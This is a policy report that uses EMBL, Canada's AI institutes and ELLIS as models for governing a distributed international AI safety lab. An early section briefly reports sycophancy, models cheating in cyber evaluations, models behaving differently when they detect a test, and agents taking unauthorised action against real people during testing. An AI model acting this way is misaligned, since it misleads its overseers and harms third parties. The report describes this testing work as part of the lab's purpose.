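# Multi-site scientific institutions as models for a distributed AI safety lab

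## What a multi-site laboratory is, and what an AI safety lab would need

A multi-site laboratory is a research organisation that works in several cities under some common direction. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) has worked this way since the 1970s, and Canada and Europe have since built looser arrangements for research on artificial intelligence. These examples are relevant to the current policy question of how to set up a public, international AI safety lab, which would study how to make advanced AI systems reliable and how to test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Proposals for international AI laboratories differ over where the staff should work. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, for instance, recommended an American university campus with possible satellite centres.

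### What the lab would do

Much of the work is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. A familiar failure is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them regardless of the facts. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, published the paper *Ask Don't Tell*, which found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the answer is.

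Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of an AI model's computation do what, since nobody writes the billions of numbers in a modern model by hand. *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a European public laboratory, gives the example of "Golden Gate Claude". Researchers at the company Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model brought up the bridge in conversations on any subject.

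Testing means setting a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through simulated multi-step cyber-attacks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish. Such results take skill to interpret. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a report backed by some 30 countries.

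### What it would need

A distributed AI safety lab would first need researchers, who are scarce. The AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is very large for this field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations in the field, lists 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two well-known independent testers, and 8 at the interpretability group Timaeus. Companies compete for the same people. The London policy institute Chatham House warned that a public laboratory would need incentives to match private industry, and Juijn and colleagues budgeted an average of €500,000 per employee per year, though for a laboratory that would also build large models.

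The lab would also need compute, the specialised computing capacity for training, running and studying AI models. Testing takes far less compute than building a leading model, but a lab that uses too little can underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computation. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Staff and computing hardware can be in different places, which makes it easier to run a lab across several sites. Juijn and colleagues point to the United States, where much of the talent is in California and many of the data centres are in Arizona. They say the hardware for a single large training run cannot be spread far apart, because the chips must exchange data at high speed.

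Model access is harder to buy. It means having the permission and technical means to study a model beyond what ordinary users can do, sometimes before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion. Evaluators can often only send questions and read the replies, and they rarely if ever see training data or a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access, and at the lowest level, outside testers can offer only basic assurance. The AI Security Institute does test leading models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies, but a new international lab would have to earn the companies' trust from scratch. Not every project needs such access, though. Chatham House notes that interpretability work may not require the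 latest models.

Companies will ask about security before they share anything, because deep access can mean that the lab holds a copy of a model worth stealing. Juijn and colleagues propose light protection for research that anyone may read, and much heavier protection, against organised crime and capable state hackers, for models with dangerous abilities. The lab must also guard against its own experiments. During a cyber test in 2026 that should have been routine, AI agents at the AI Security Institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On October 1 the institute described the changes it had made to its testing environment.

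An AI safety lab would also need to move quickly, because a lab whose members need a year to agree on a new test will be testing for the previous generation of models. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task a leading model can finish alone had been doubling every few months. The International AI Safety Report published its first edition in January 2025 and added an interim update that October. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which the report's writers published in Transformer, explains that they added the update because one report a year could not keep up.

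### Why several sites, and why not

The main scientific argument for several sites is that researchers cluster in a few cities and many will not leave them. Juijn and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain. An older map, CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States*, shows several hubs on each American coast, with San Francisco among the main ones. A national institute can also demand a lot of its recruits. In one advertisement, the AI Security Institute asks staff to live in the UK and spend at least three days a week in its London office. In another, it says applicants should normally have lived in the country for five years, for security clearance. A researcher whose family is in Montreal could not take a job on those terms without moving, but could work for a lab with a site there.

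It is unclear how many people a wider search would bring in. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) report in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. They take this as a sign that a partnership of middle-sized powers could bring many of them home. But the figure includes people who left long ago and are settled in California, so it is better evidence of where researchers have ties than of where they would accept a job.

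Another reason is to be near the companies. Chatham House reports a worry that a central public lab would draw safety researchers away from the commercial laboratories, where they can watch risks develop. A site in San Francisco would ease that worry, but it would put part of the lab far from the states that pay for it.

Those states want something in return, such as hosting the lab. CERIC-ERIC's *Legal and Governance Issues*, a training text on shared European research facilities, advises partners to agree early on how they will pick a host country, including whether the choice will depend on science, politics or who pays most. With several sites, more than one country can host. Unlike the other reasons for a multi-site lab, this one helps get the lab founded but doesn't improve its research, and Juijn and colleagues regard it as a temptation to resist.

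Part of the delay in decisions that critics blame on scattered sites comes from having many governments involved, and a single campus would not remove it. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* lists both the number of physical sites and the growing diversity of partners among the things that make large facilities complex. The two are easy to confuse, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does its work in one place and still has two delegates from each member state on its council. Governments that share a laboratory want control because they answer to their parliaments for the money, but CERIC-ERIC observes that managers still need authority to make timely decisions without going back to every partner.

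Splitting a lab across distant sites can leave each site with too small a team. A lab of 100 researchers spread evenly over six cities has about 17 in each, who must either cover alignment, interpretability and testing between them or specialise. Abecassis and colleagues favour a "semi-distributed structure" with fewer core facilities than member states, so that each facility keeps a critical mass of talent.

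Every site also needs its own administration. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning groups, recommends that each member group have a coordinator working at least half-time and a public relations person working at least one-fifth time. Across 42 groups, that comes to the equivalent of about 29 full-time non-research posts. Security costs also rise with the number of sites, since guarding one secure testing room is cheaper than guarding six. The International Center for Future Generations, the think tank behind *CERN for AI*, argues that concentrating work in one place also makes strict protection and graded access easier to enforce.

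### Three ways to arrange it

What kind of institution a laboratory is depends more on the legal ties between its sites than on geography. Under the definition in Instruct-ERIC's *About European Research Infrastructures*, even a "single-sited" facility may occupy a few complementary sites. The legal ties take three common forms.

A multi-site laboratory is a single legal body that employs the staff at all its sites. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), for example, is an intergovernmental organisation, which means that states created it by treaty and it has its own legal personality. It was founded in 1974 and employs more than 1,800 people at its headquarters in Heidelberg and at sites in Barcelona, Grenoble, Hamburg, Rome and Hinxton, near Cambridge. Each site outside Heidelberg has a speciality, such as structural biology in Grenoble or open data resources in Hinxton.

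Setting up another such body by treaty would be hard. CERIC-ERIC calls the form ideal from a laboratory's point of view, but each country's parliament must approve the treaty, and governments have come to dislike such bodies' independence and rigid budgets. Since 2009, European Union law has offered a lighter legal form for shared research facilities.

A federation of institutes is a group of independent institutes that have their own boards but share a funder or coordinator. Canada has three such institutes for AI, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which work together under a 2017 national strategy. The research organisation CIFAR coordinates them, and CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* reports that the strategy supports more than 125 leading researchers.

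In a network of units, groups stay part of their universities and accept common entry standards and programmes. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, uses a strict selection process to admit groups of leading AI scientists at existing research institutions. In autumn 2025 it had 42 full units in 17 countries and two newly created institutes.

The word "unit" means different things at EMBL and ELLIS. An EMBL unit is a department of one employer. EMBL sorts its research groups into nine units by scientific subject or by site. Five are in Heidelberg, including genome biology and developmental biology, and the groups in Rome form a single unit. An ELLIS unit is a local group of researchers at one or more host institutions, which ELLIS admits after a review. ELLIS's *Call for Proposals* (2025) normally asks for at least five research leaders, an annual budget of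 at least €1.5 million and a yearly fee of €20,000, and no longer requires everyone to work in the same city. ELLIS Unit Franconia, one of seven recent additions, brings together CAIDAS, the AI and data science centre at the University of Würzburg, and two other universities in the region.

### Four questions to ask of each institution

EMBL, the Canadian institutes and ELLIS differ most in who employs the researchers, who pays and for how long, who chooses the research, and who can open or close a site.

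The employer decides whom to hire, what to pay and whether a scientist can move from one city to another without changing jobs. A treaty organisation can set its own employment rules, whereas staff of the lighter European form come under the labour law of the country where their site is. An AI safety lab would also have to deal with security clearances, which national authorities grant and a common employment contract would not replace.

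An institution receives core funding for its general work and wins grants for single projects. Core funding lets a lab keep a testing team together between model releases. Finance ministries dislike the rigidity of treaty budgets, but that rigidity guarantees funding for the scientists who depend on them.

Control over the choice of research depends on who can vote and which decisions they vote on. CERIC-ERIC recommends one vote per country, because smaller states tend to lose interest when large funders can outvote them. It also recommends that the governing body approve strategy and leave execution to managers, with independent scientific advisers between the two, and says that micromanagement by funders leads to "disastrous results".

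An institution's power to open and close sites can be slight or very great. The Modena ELLIS Unit recently won another five-year term after a detailed new application, formal support from all its host organisations and an evaluation by ELLIS. If ELLIS had refused, the unit would have lost the ELLIS name and programmes, but its researchers would have kept their university posts. A single laboratory that closes a site must move or dismiss its own staff, and the government that loses the site is likely to be one of the laboratory's funders.

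## 1963 to 1975: EMBL's treaty and its first sites outside headquarters

EMBL began as a plan for a single campus. Its founders were molecular biologists who wanted their field to have an equivalent of the physics laboratory CERN. They needed more than ten years to get governments to agree, and by then the plan had shrunk to a fairly small headquarters in Heidelberg with outposts in Hamburg and Grenoble. The new design had helped to win over some of the plan's opponents.

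### A CERN for biology

In December 1962 John Kendrew, a Cambridge crystallographer who had just received a Nobel Prize, and James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, visited CERN's director, Victor Weisskopf. Weisskopf had probably been thinking about a biology laboratory beside CERN for some time, and Kendrew took the idea forward. The physicist Leo Szilard is usually said to have proposed a European biology laboratory at the meeting, but he had already returned to Washington, according to *The meeting at CERN*, a short history by EMBO, the association that the biologists later founded.

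EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, came out of a meeting at Ravello in Italy in September 1963. Kendrew wanted a central laboratory. The British geneticist Conrad Waddington wanted a network of fellowships, courses and visits between laboratories that already existed. The biologists endorsed both proposals and founded EMBO in July 1964, but they started with the network. Kendrew recalled in an interview (EMBL, *I believe that international activity is very important in building world peace*, 2017) that the network was much easier politically than the laboratory. He said biology had no equivalent of CERN's machine, which no single country could build.

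In his first plan, Kendrew tried to get round this by emphasising the cost of staff rather than equipment. According to Cassata's archival history, *Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor* (2026), he argued that countries could afford each technique in molecular biology by itself, but that most could not afford a full set of specialists working side by side. He asked for at least 150 scientists, $5 million to start and about $2 million a year in a five-page proposal.

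The Volkswagen Foundation, a German charity, paid for EMBO's early work. EMBO then turned to governments for lasting support, and in February 1969 they signed an agreement to create the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC), an intergovernmental body that funds EMBO's fellowships and courses. Each state paid in proportion to the size of its economy. The agreement also allowed for "special projects", which could include a laboratory. Governments had agreed to share the cost of a network and had a regular place to negotiate before any of them committed money to a building.

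### Why some scientists and governments resisted

EMBO wrote its first detailed plan for the laboratory in 1967, after a meeting in Nice, where France hoped to host the laboratory. The plan had grown well beyond Kendrew's five pages and called for 385 staff in the first year and 567 after four years, at a running cost of $8 million to $9 million a year.

British officials and scientists led the opposition. They argued that an international body for one discipline would compartmentalize European science and take money from the universities. In West Germany, the foundation that funds university research feared losing its scientists to the new laboratory. Sweden's delegates, and at first West Germany's, thought the plan was vague and premature.

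EMBO's supporters answered that CERN had strengthened university physics by training future professors. They also expected the laboratory to keep young Europeans from leaving for the United States. In a note to the other governments, Britain called EMBO's claims "mainly subjective". The criticism was reasonable, since much of the case rested on the opinions of eminent scientists. One of them, the German chemist Manfred Eigen, had asked twenty colleagues about the idea. All agreed that Europe needed the laboratory, but none was ready to commit to a full-time job there.

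The comparison with CERN troubled some supporters too. Eigen doubted that governments would pay just so scientists could exchange ideas. The Oxford biochemist Rodney Porter thought the only overwhelming argument for an international laboratory was the need for equipment too large and expensive for one country.

Britain's alternative, which its officials called the "split lab", would have linked the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge with selected Max Planck institutes in West Germany and the Pasteur Institute in Paris, in a federation much like the one Canada later built for AI. A British working party favoured it in early 1969 because researchers would stay close to their universities and because a single laboratory would cost too much. Britain also had a national interest in the plan, which officials thought would make the most of the country's lead in the field. West Germany's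 science council replied that only a central laboratory would excite young scientists, and EMBO's council formally rejected the British idea in June 1969. Nobody tried the split lab, so its scientific merits remain unknown.

### A smaller laboratory with outstations

In November 1969 EMBO brought 42 people, most of them scientists, to a hotel on Lake Konstanz to rethink the plan. Several of the best known, including Watson and Francis Crick, wanted a smaller laboratory. The Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner warned that the project would die while people were still discussing it, and proposed starting with a nucleus of 30 to 50 researchers. He also thought EMBO should drop one of its main arguments, that molecular biology was short of support in Europe, because this was no longer true. He thought the laboratory should instead offer young scientists facilities that universities could not provide.

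The revised plan, which EMBO finished in early 1970, cut the laboratory to between a quarter and a fifth of its previous size, with only about eight permanent scientific posts. It put much more weight on developing instruments and set aside space for visitors from national laboratories to carry out their own projects. It also introduced the "outstation", a small branch of the laboratory beside a large machine that belonged to someone else. Unlike the institutes in the split lab, an outstation would be part of the central laboratory.

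The British working party accepted the new plan in February 1970, less than a year after it had favoured the split lab. Its members now thought that the size was right and that Britain would find it hard to fund such research alone. They also saw a chance to host the laboratory. At the EMBC's meeting in April, every delegation except Sweden's fully supported the plan.

Britain was also trying to join the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, and wanted to show commitment to European projects. Charles de Gaulle, who had twice vetoed its application, resigned as French president in April 1969. Earlier historians attributed EMBL's success to this better political climate and to the growth of molecular biology in national institutions, which made a central laboratory less threatening. Cassata objects that national opposition was still strong in 1969 and 1970, and gives much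 of the credit to the EMBC, where scientists could revise a plan and bring it back to the same governments. Britain's change of mind supports this view, though it is unclear how far Britain would have moved if it had not wanted to join the Communities.

Choosing the headquarters took until 1971. Many in EMBO had always wanted Geneva, but CERN was about to build a large new accelerator there, and countries that had lost the contest to host it wanted something else. West Germany, the EMBC's largest contributor, was one of them. Britain withdrew its proposed site, partly because EMBO wanted Kendrew as director and a British director ruled out a British location.

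The German government first offered Munich as the site. EMBO's visiting parties preferred Heidelberg, where biologists could share a canteen with a physics institute and would not be overshadowed by a much bigger campus. Some also disliked Munich because of its part in the rise of Nazism, a reason given in private letters and Swiss diplomatic reports but in no official document. Hugh Huxley, a Cambridge biophysicist, protested that a laboratory built around instruments needed the larger physics institute near Munich.

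### What the states signed

The EMBC approved the project on 28 June 1972. On 10 May 1973, representatives of Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom signed the treaty at CERN. It would take effect once a majority of the ten states had ratified it, as long as the ratifying states included West Germany, the host, and would together pay at least 70% of the contributions.

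The second condition was harder to meet. The dates and shares in the United Nations' *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1974) show that seven states had ratified by April 1974 but accounted for only 61% of the funding. France, whose share was almost 23%, ratified on 4 July 1974, and EMBL came into legal existence that day.

Article II restricts EMBL to work "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions". EMBL must also avoid duplicating those institutions' work, provide facilities for visiting scientists and offer advanced training. These clauses addressed the universities' complaint that they would be paying for a competitor. Countries with their own public AI testing institutes would probably ask an international AI safety lab for a similar promise.

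The same article requires EMBL to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, with no exception for dangerous or confidential findings. A lab that tests whether AI models could help someone build a weapon, or that studies a company's unreleased model, could not adopt this clause unchanged.

The member states govern EMBL through a council, on which each has one vote and up to two delegates. The council appoints a director-general by a two-thirds majority of all members. The director-general appoints and dismisses staff, but the council must approve decisions about senior people. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise to respect that. Kendrew, the first director-general, firmly opposed national hiring quotas in his dealings with the council. A separate committee gives scientific advice, and the council appoints its members as individuals,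 not as representatives of their countries.

Every three years the council sets a new scale of contributions, based on each state's average national income over the latest three years with published figures. It can reduce the contribution of a poorer country, or of any state that would otherwise pay more than 30% of the total. A country that joins later also pays towards the buildings and equipment the others have already bought.

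The council must also agree unanimously on how much EMBL may spend over several years and how long members must take part, in a plan called the Indicative Scheme. A single state can hold up a new scheme, but once the council has agreed to it, no state can lower the spending ceiling or shorten the period unless every other voting state consents. The director-general can therefore hire people and order equipment with some confidence that the money will come.

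The rules for leaving protect the same commitment. No state could give notice of withdrawal during the treaty's first six years. Notice now takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a government that gives it in March must pay until December of the next year, and longer if its agreed period of participation is still running. A member that falls two years behind with its payments loses its vote, and the other members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations.

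### How the votes work today

EMBL still uses the voting rules of 1973, although it now has 29 member states. An annual budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. Those states must also either provide at least two-thirds of the contributions or include all but one of the states voting.

If all 29 vote, a budget needs 20 votes, because two-thirds of 29 is about 19.3. The contributions in EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show what the second test adds. In 2025, members paid €161.7 million in ordinary contributions, of which Germany paid 20.6%, the United Kingdom 14.6%, France 13.8% and Italy 10.3%. The table assumes that every state votes and that states not named in a given row vote yes.

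| States voting against | Votes in favour | Contributions in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 28 | 79.4% | Passes |
| Germany and Italy | 27 | 69.2% | Passes |
| Germany and France | 27 | 65.6% | Fails |
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 27 | 64.8% | Fails |
| France and the United Kingdom | 27 | 71.5% | Passes |
| The ten smallest contributors | 19 | 97.6% | Fails |

Germany cannot block a budget alone, but it can with either France or the United Kingdom, because the remaining states then provide less than two-thirds of the contributions. Ten small states that together pay only 2.4% can also block one. Large and small members therefore each need some support from the other group to pass a budget.

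No state pays more than a third, so the "all but one" rule makes no difference when everyone votes. If one state did pay more than a third, the rule would prevent it from vetoing every budget by itself.

Large states have found it harder to block a budget as EMBL has grown. Under the contribution scale attached to the 1973 treaty, France and the United Kingdom together provided 41%, enough to stop a budget. On the 2025 figures they provide 28% and would need another sizeable contributor, such as Spain, to join them.

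Opening a site outside headquarters requires the approval of two-thirds of the states voting, regardless of how much they contribute. That is again 20 states if all 29 vote. In principle, the 20 smallest contributors, which paid 19% of the total in 2025, could open a site against the wishes of the nine states that paid 81%. But the large funders could refuse to pay for it, because the annual budget must pass the contributions test and every state voting must agree to the multi-year ceiling.

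### Why Hamburg and Grenoble

EMBL's first two outside sites date from 1975, and both stood beside machines built for physics. The Hamburg site goes back to Kenneth Holmes, a British biophysicist who wanted to see how the proteins in a muscle move when it contracts. The usual method was X-ray diffraction, in which researchers pass X-rays through a sample and work out its structure from the pattern they make on the other side. Muscle is mostly water and gives a faint pattern, so a single picture could take weeks with an ordinary X-ray source.

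A synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, offered a much stronger beam. Electrons travelling round the ring give off X-rays, which the physicists who ran these machines regarded as waste. Holmes approached DESY, the particle physics laboratory in Hamburg, in 1964, but its X-rays were still too weak. By 1969 DESY was running at higher energy, and in 1970 Holmes and two colleagues took the first diffraction photograph with synchrotron radiation, using a strip of insect flight muscle.

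According to EMBL (2025), Holmes had by then built a whole laboratory at DESY, well beyond his remit and before any government had approved the plans for EMBL. The German research foundation and later EMBO paid the salaries, the federal research ministry paid for the building, and the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research, where Holmes worked, bought the equipment, according to the institute's *How x-ray diffraction with synchrotron radiation got started*. The ministry may have hoped to improve Germany's chances of hosting EMBL. When the treaty came into force in 1974, EMBL took over the project, and on 21 April 1975 it signed an agreement with DESY to make Hamburg an official site.

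The agreement included a new experimental building at DORIS, a storage ring that DESY was constructing for particle physics. EMBL needed only the building and its instruments to use an accelerator that it could hardly have justified for biology alone. EMBL's *A Machine Called DORIS* (2025) describes years of frustrating work before Huxley's team, working in Hamburg and at a British synchrotron, showed in 1980 how the muscle proteins pull past each other.

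In Grenoble the machine was a nuclear reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin, which France and Germany had founded in 1967 to produce intense beams of neutrons. Neutrons reveal details of biological molecules that X-rays miss. Kendrew visited in November 1970 with a group of British government advisers. According to *Neutrons for Science*, a history of the institute, the visit had consequences for EMBL. EMBO proposed an outstation at the institute in 1971, and the reactor reached full power that December.

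Britain spent the next months deciding whether to build its own reactor, then joined the institute as an equal partner in January 1973. EMBL's three largest contributors were therefore already paying for the reactor when EMBL agreed in 1975 to set up a site next to it. That must have made the choice easier to defend at home, since the governments would get more use out of a reactor they had already bought.

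Scientists had to go to Hamburg and Grenoble because the accelerator and the reactor there could not be moved to Heidelberg. An AI safety lab can use computers in another city, so it would need some other reason for each site.

EMBL's Grenoble site started modestly, in rented rooms in a building that was empty when Andrew Miller, the site's first head, first saw it. Miller had used neutrons to study collagen, a protein in skin and tendons, when few biologists had tried them. He told EMBL that a major challenge was convincing other scientists that neutrons were useful in biology at all. In 1977, EMBL and the institute signed their first agreement on sharing resources and facilities (EMBL, 2025).

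## 1975 to 2026: how EMBL grew to six sites and remained one laboratory

After Hamburg and Grenoble, EMBL opened no new site for almost twenty years. It then opened sites at Hinxton in 1994, Monterotondo near Rome in 1999 and Barcelona in 2017. None of these three needed an accelerator or a reactor, so EMBL could have put the work elsewhere. That makes them a better guide than Hamburg and Grenoble to the choices facing an AI safety lab.

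### Hinxton and the contest to host it

In 1980 EMBL set up the world's first central store of DNA sequences, a data library in Heidelberg. Graham Cameron, who ran it, expected sequencing to transform biology, but only if somebody archived the results, annotated them and made them public. EMBL credits Cameron with the idea for the European Bioinformatics Institute, which would use computers to store and analyse biological data on a much larger scale.

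EMBL held an open competition to host the institute. The biologists Michael Ashburner and John Sulston led a British bid for Cambridge, backed by the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. According to Wellcome Collection's *European Molecular Biology Laboratory*, a guide to Sulston's papers, the trust strengthened the bid by buying the Hinxton site where the Sanger Centre, a large DNA-sequencing laboratory, was a tenant. The institute would have a permanent home there, next to a major source of the data it stored.

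The guide dates EMBL's decision to 1992, but Hansard (1993) is probably more reliable. It records a minister announcing on 10 March 1993 that EMBL's council had chosen the British bid the day before. In September 1994 a small group moved from Heidelberg to what one employee remembered as "a couple of Portakabins and a hole in the ground". By 2019 about 800 people worked there.

### The funding crisis of 1999

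The institute got nearly half its money from the European Union. In March 1999 the European Commission announced that its new research programme would not provide core funding or cover operating costs. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, national governments had asked for this rule because they wanted to decide which large science centres to support. The institute's managers missed the rule in the small print, and the Commission rejected their applications.

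Cameron, by then one of the institute's two heads, warned that it would have to abandon major projects, including the DNA database. Demand for its services was growing by 15% a month, and a draft of the human genome was due within months. Ashburner, the other head, wrote to *Nature* in November 1999 asking for lasting support, and 64 researchers signed the letter with him.

EMBL's council met the same month and, according to EMBL's newsletter to staff, agreed in principle to cover the deficit for 2000 and asked the director-general for a supplementary budget. It also promised to do its best to maintain and develop the institute under the next Indicative Scheme, the multi-year funding plan. The British delegates said Britain would provide money if there was an immediate shortfall. The institute thus had support from a parent organisation with 16 member states and from a host government with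 a strong interest in keeping it open.

The emergency money did not settle the long-term question. ERCIM's *The Keynote*, an article in the magazine of a European computing consortium, complained that ArrayExpress, an internationally respected database, still lacked funding after the money arrived. The Commission later awarded what CORDIS, the EU's research news service, called its largest ever grant for bioinformatics. EMBL-EBI, as the institute is now known, later reported that about 50% of its funding came from EMBL and about 20% from the EU. The Wellcome Trust and two British research councils also paid to expand the building.

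The EU still supports the institute through grants. *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, October 2026) reported new funding for three resources that the institute runs with partners. The largest grant, €30 million, went to UniProt, a protein database. The British government also makes an additional contribution, €10.9 million in 2025, to the institute's data infrastructure.

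Scientists around the world use these databases, which need staff and computers every year, but project grants often exclude such costs. An AI safety lab that maintained a shared set of tests would have the same problem.

### Rome and Barcelona

In 1994 EMBL's council committed to a programme of mouse biology at Monterotondo, with four research groups, but EMBL and Italy did not sign a formal agreement until 1999. The site became EMBL Rome in 2017, and its research has shifted to neurobiology and epigenetics, the study of how cells control gene activity without changing the DNA.

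The Barcelona site also took a long time to set up. EMBL had to plan the science and get its council's approval while it negotiated with the Spanish government departments for foreign affairs, research, finance and social affairs, and it says both processes took many years. The two sides signed the agreement in April 2017, and EMBL appointed James Sharpe to head the site a month later.

Spain offered a special contribution for the first years. The Catalan government owns the site's building, which stands on a biomedical research campus. The neighbouring Centre for Genomic Regulation had supported the plan from the start and agreed to give EMBL's researchers access to its laboratory equipment and computing services, with help from the Spanish government. EMBL expected this to encourage close collaboration. It also meant that the small new site did not have to buy everything itself.

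Scientists at EMBL Barcelona study how tissues and organs develop, a subject EMBL chose partly because it would complement the medical research already on the campus. Unlike the work in Hamburg, this research could have been done elsewhere, but the campus made it cheaper and gave the scientists useful neighbours.

### Six sites in the five largest contributors

The table shows what each site does and how much its host state paid towards EMBL's ordinary contributions in 2025.

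| Site | Since | Main work | Host state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 1974 | Headquarters, five EMBL units, shared laboratory facilities, training | Germany, 20.6% |
| Hamburg | 1975 | Structural and infection biology, using X-rays from DESY | Germany, as above |
| Grenoble | 1975 | Structural biology and development of instruments | France, 13.8% |
| Hinxton | 1994 | Open data resources and computational biology | United Kingdom, 14.6% |
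| Rome | 1999 | Epigenetics and neurobiology | Italy, 10.3% |
| Barcelona | 2017 | Tissue biology, models of disease and imaging | Spain, 7.2% |

The five host states are also the five largest contributors. Together they paid 66.5% of contributions, just short of the two-thirds needed to pass a budget under the treaty. The other 24 members, which have no site, paid the rest.

This does not show that the hosts got their sites by paying more. Contributions depend on national income, so large economies would pay most wherever the sites were, and they are also more likely to have an accelerator or a big research campus. EMBL has kept small states as members without giving each a site. They can use its laboratories and send students there, and some have partner institutes that borrow its methods. The Nordic EMBL Partnership, for example, links four institutes at universities in Denmark, Finland,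 Norway and Sweden.

The treaty gives EMBL a stable core of funding, but that core is less than half of its income. In its annual report for 2025, EMBL reported income of €373.6 million and spending of €358 million. Member states' contributions provided 44% of the income, and special contributions another 3%. External grants brought in €72.7 million, or 19%. The European Commission and the European Research Council together supplied 38% of that grant money. The rest of the income included donations, course fees and takings from the Heidelberg canteen.

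EMBL had 1,990 full-time-equivalent staff, including 793 in research and 505 in scientific services. Staff costs made up 67% of spending. EMBL spent 32% of its budget on research and 27% on services. An AI safety lab might consider that balance, since its founders might be tempted to count only researchers.

### One employer and one plan

Each host state signs an agreement that makes the site part of EMBL's legal entity and gives its staff conditions comparable to those at its other sites. Under the Spanish agreement (EMBL, 2020), the Barcelona outstation is part of EMBL.

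When all sites share an employer, a dispute with it can involve staff at every site. In the 1990s some staff challenged the pay rise that the council had awarded for 1995, taking their case to the International Labour Organization tribunal that hears employment disputes at international bodies. The tribunal announced a ruling in July 1999, and the council agreed in principle to fund the missing adjustment, but nobody was sure how much the ruling required. Some staff wanted 8%, to make up for several years, while others would have settled for 2.1%. When the council asked the tribunal to explain, the tribunal told EMBL to carry out the ruling as EMBL understood it. The staff association reported tension throughout EMBL.

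Every five years the six sites also have to agree on a scientific plan, the EMBL Programme. Scientists, technicians, service staff and administrators contribute to the draft. The director-general chairs a strategy committee for this work, which includes heads of sites, heads of EMBL units and group leaders. An external Scientific Advisory Committee then judges whether the plan is feasible and original and makes good use of EMBL's strengths. The council approves the Programme, and the member states agree on the Indicative Scheme that pays for it.

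Governments see the draft Programme well before they vote on it. In early 2000, almost a year before the council's vote on the plan for 2001 to 2005, Fotis Kafatos, then director-general, was travelling to every member state to discuss it with scientists and ministries. EMBL treats the Programme as a broad guide because methods unknown at the start of a five-year period can be essential by the end.

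The current Programme, which EMBL (2022) called *Molecules to Ecosystems*, runs from 2022 to 2026. It has seven research themes that cut across the sites:

- the molecules from which cells are built
- the development of cells and organisms
- communities of microbes
- infection
- human health in its environment
- life on a planetary scale
- theory

EMBL sometimes counts data science as an eighth theme, and the Programme connects data science centres at all six sites.

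The themes give groups in different cities a reason to plan together, but the groups may still work separately. EMBL's 2025 annual report picked one highlight for each of the seven themes, and five of those highlights each came from a single site. For example, the infection biology highlight came from Grenoble, although Hamburg also works on infection biology.

### Who runs the sites

A head of site leads research at that site and helps the director-general represent EMBL in the host country. In Heidelberg, each EMBL unit has its own head, and a separate head of site deals with German research bodies and coordinates science, administration and operations. At the other sites, the roles of unit head and head of site overlap more.

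The heads of EMBL's sites and units sit on the Extended Directorate, which, according to EMBL, advises the director-general on scientific, political, technical and administrative questions. It cannot overrule the director-general. According to EMBL's *Senior Scientists*, the unit heads and senior scientists also meet six times a year, in Heidelberg and at the other sites, and the hosts present their research. These meetings require travel and time, but they oblige leaders to see what the other sites are doing.

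International experts review some of EMBL's units each year. In 2025 they reviewed cell biology and biophysics in Heidelberg, the research groups at Hinxton and all of EMBL Grenoble. The Grenoble site does X-ray crystallography with a synchrotron that opened nearby in 1994, but it has been moving towards cryo-electron microscopy, which uses an electron microscope to image frozen samples. The synchrotron may therefore matter less to the site in future. EMBL's published summaries of the three reviews contain only praise, so they give little idea of how demanding the reviewers were.

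### People and services that cross sites

A site cannot hire a group leader on its own. A search committee interviews the candidates and recommends one to EMBL's Senior Scientist Committee and then to the Scientific Advisory Committee. *Group leader recruitment*, EMBL's guide for applicants, sets no restrictions on nationality.

A new group leader receives funding for roughly four or five people without having to win a grant, and any grants are extra. The money covers the leader's post, a technician, an average of two PhD students, and a postdoctoral researcher for one year. Groups this small cannot own every expensive instrument, so EMBL provides many services centrally, either free or for the cost of materials.

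The common PhD programme began in 1983, and in 1997 the council gave EMBL the right to award its own degrees. Since 1999 all first-year students have taken the same introductory course, whichever site they join. In 2025 the programme received 2,949 applications and 49 students started. EMBL had 235 PhD students in all.

In 2007 EMBL added EIPOD, a scheme for postdocs whose projects join different research groups and disciplines. The EU has helped fund it since 2009. EIPOD postdocs held 47 of EMBL's 245 postdoctoral posts in 2025. It is EMBL's most direct way to connect groups, because one person has to make the joint project work. However, EMBL describes it as linking research groups, which may be in the same city.

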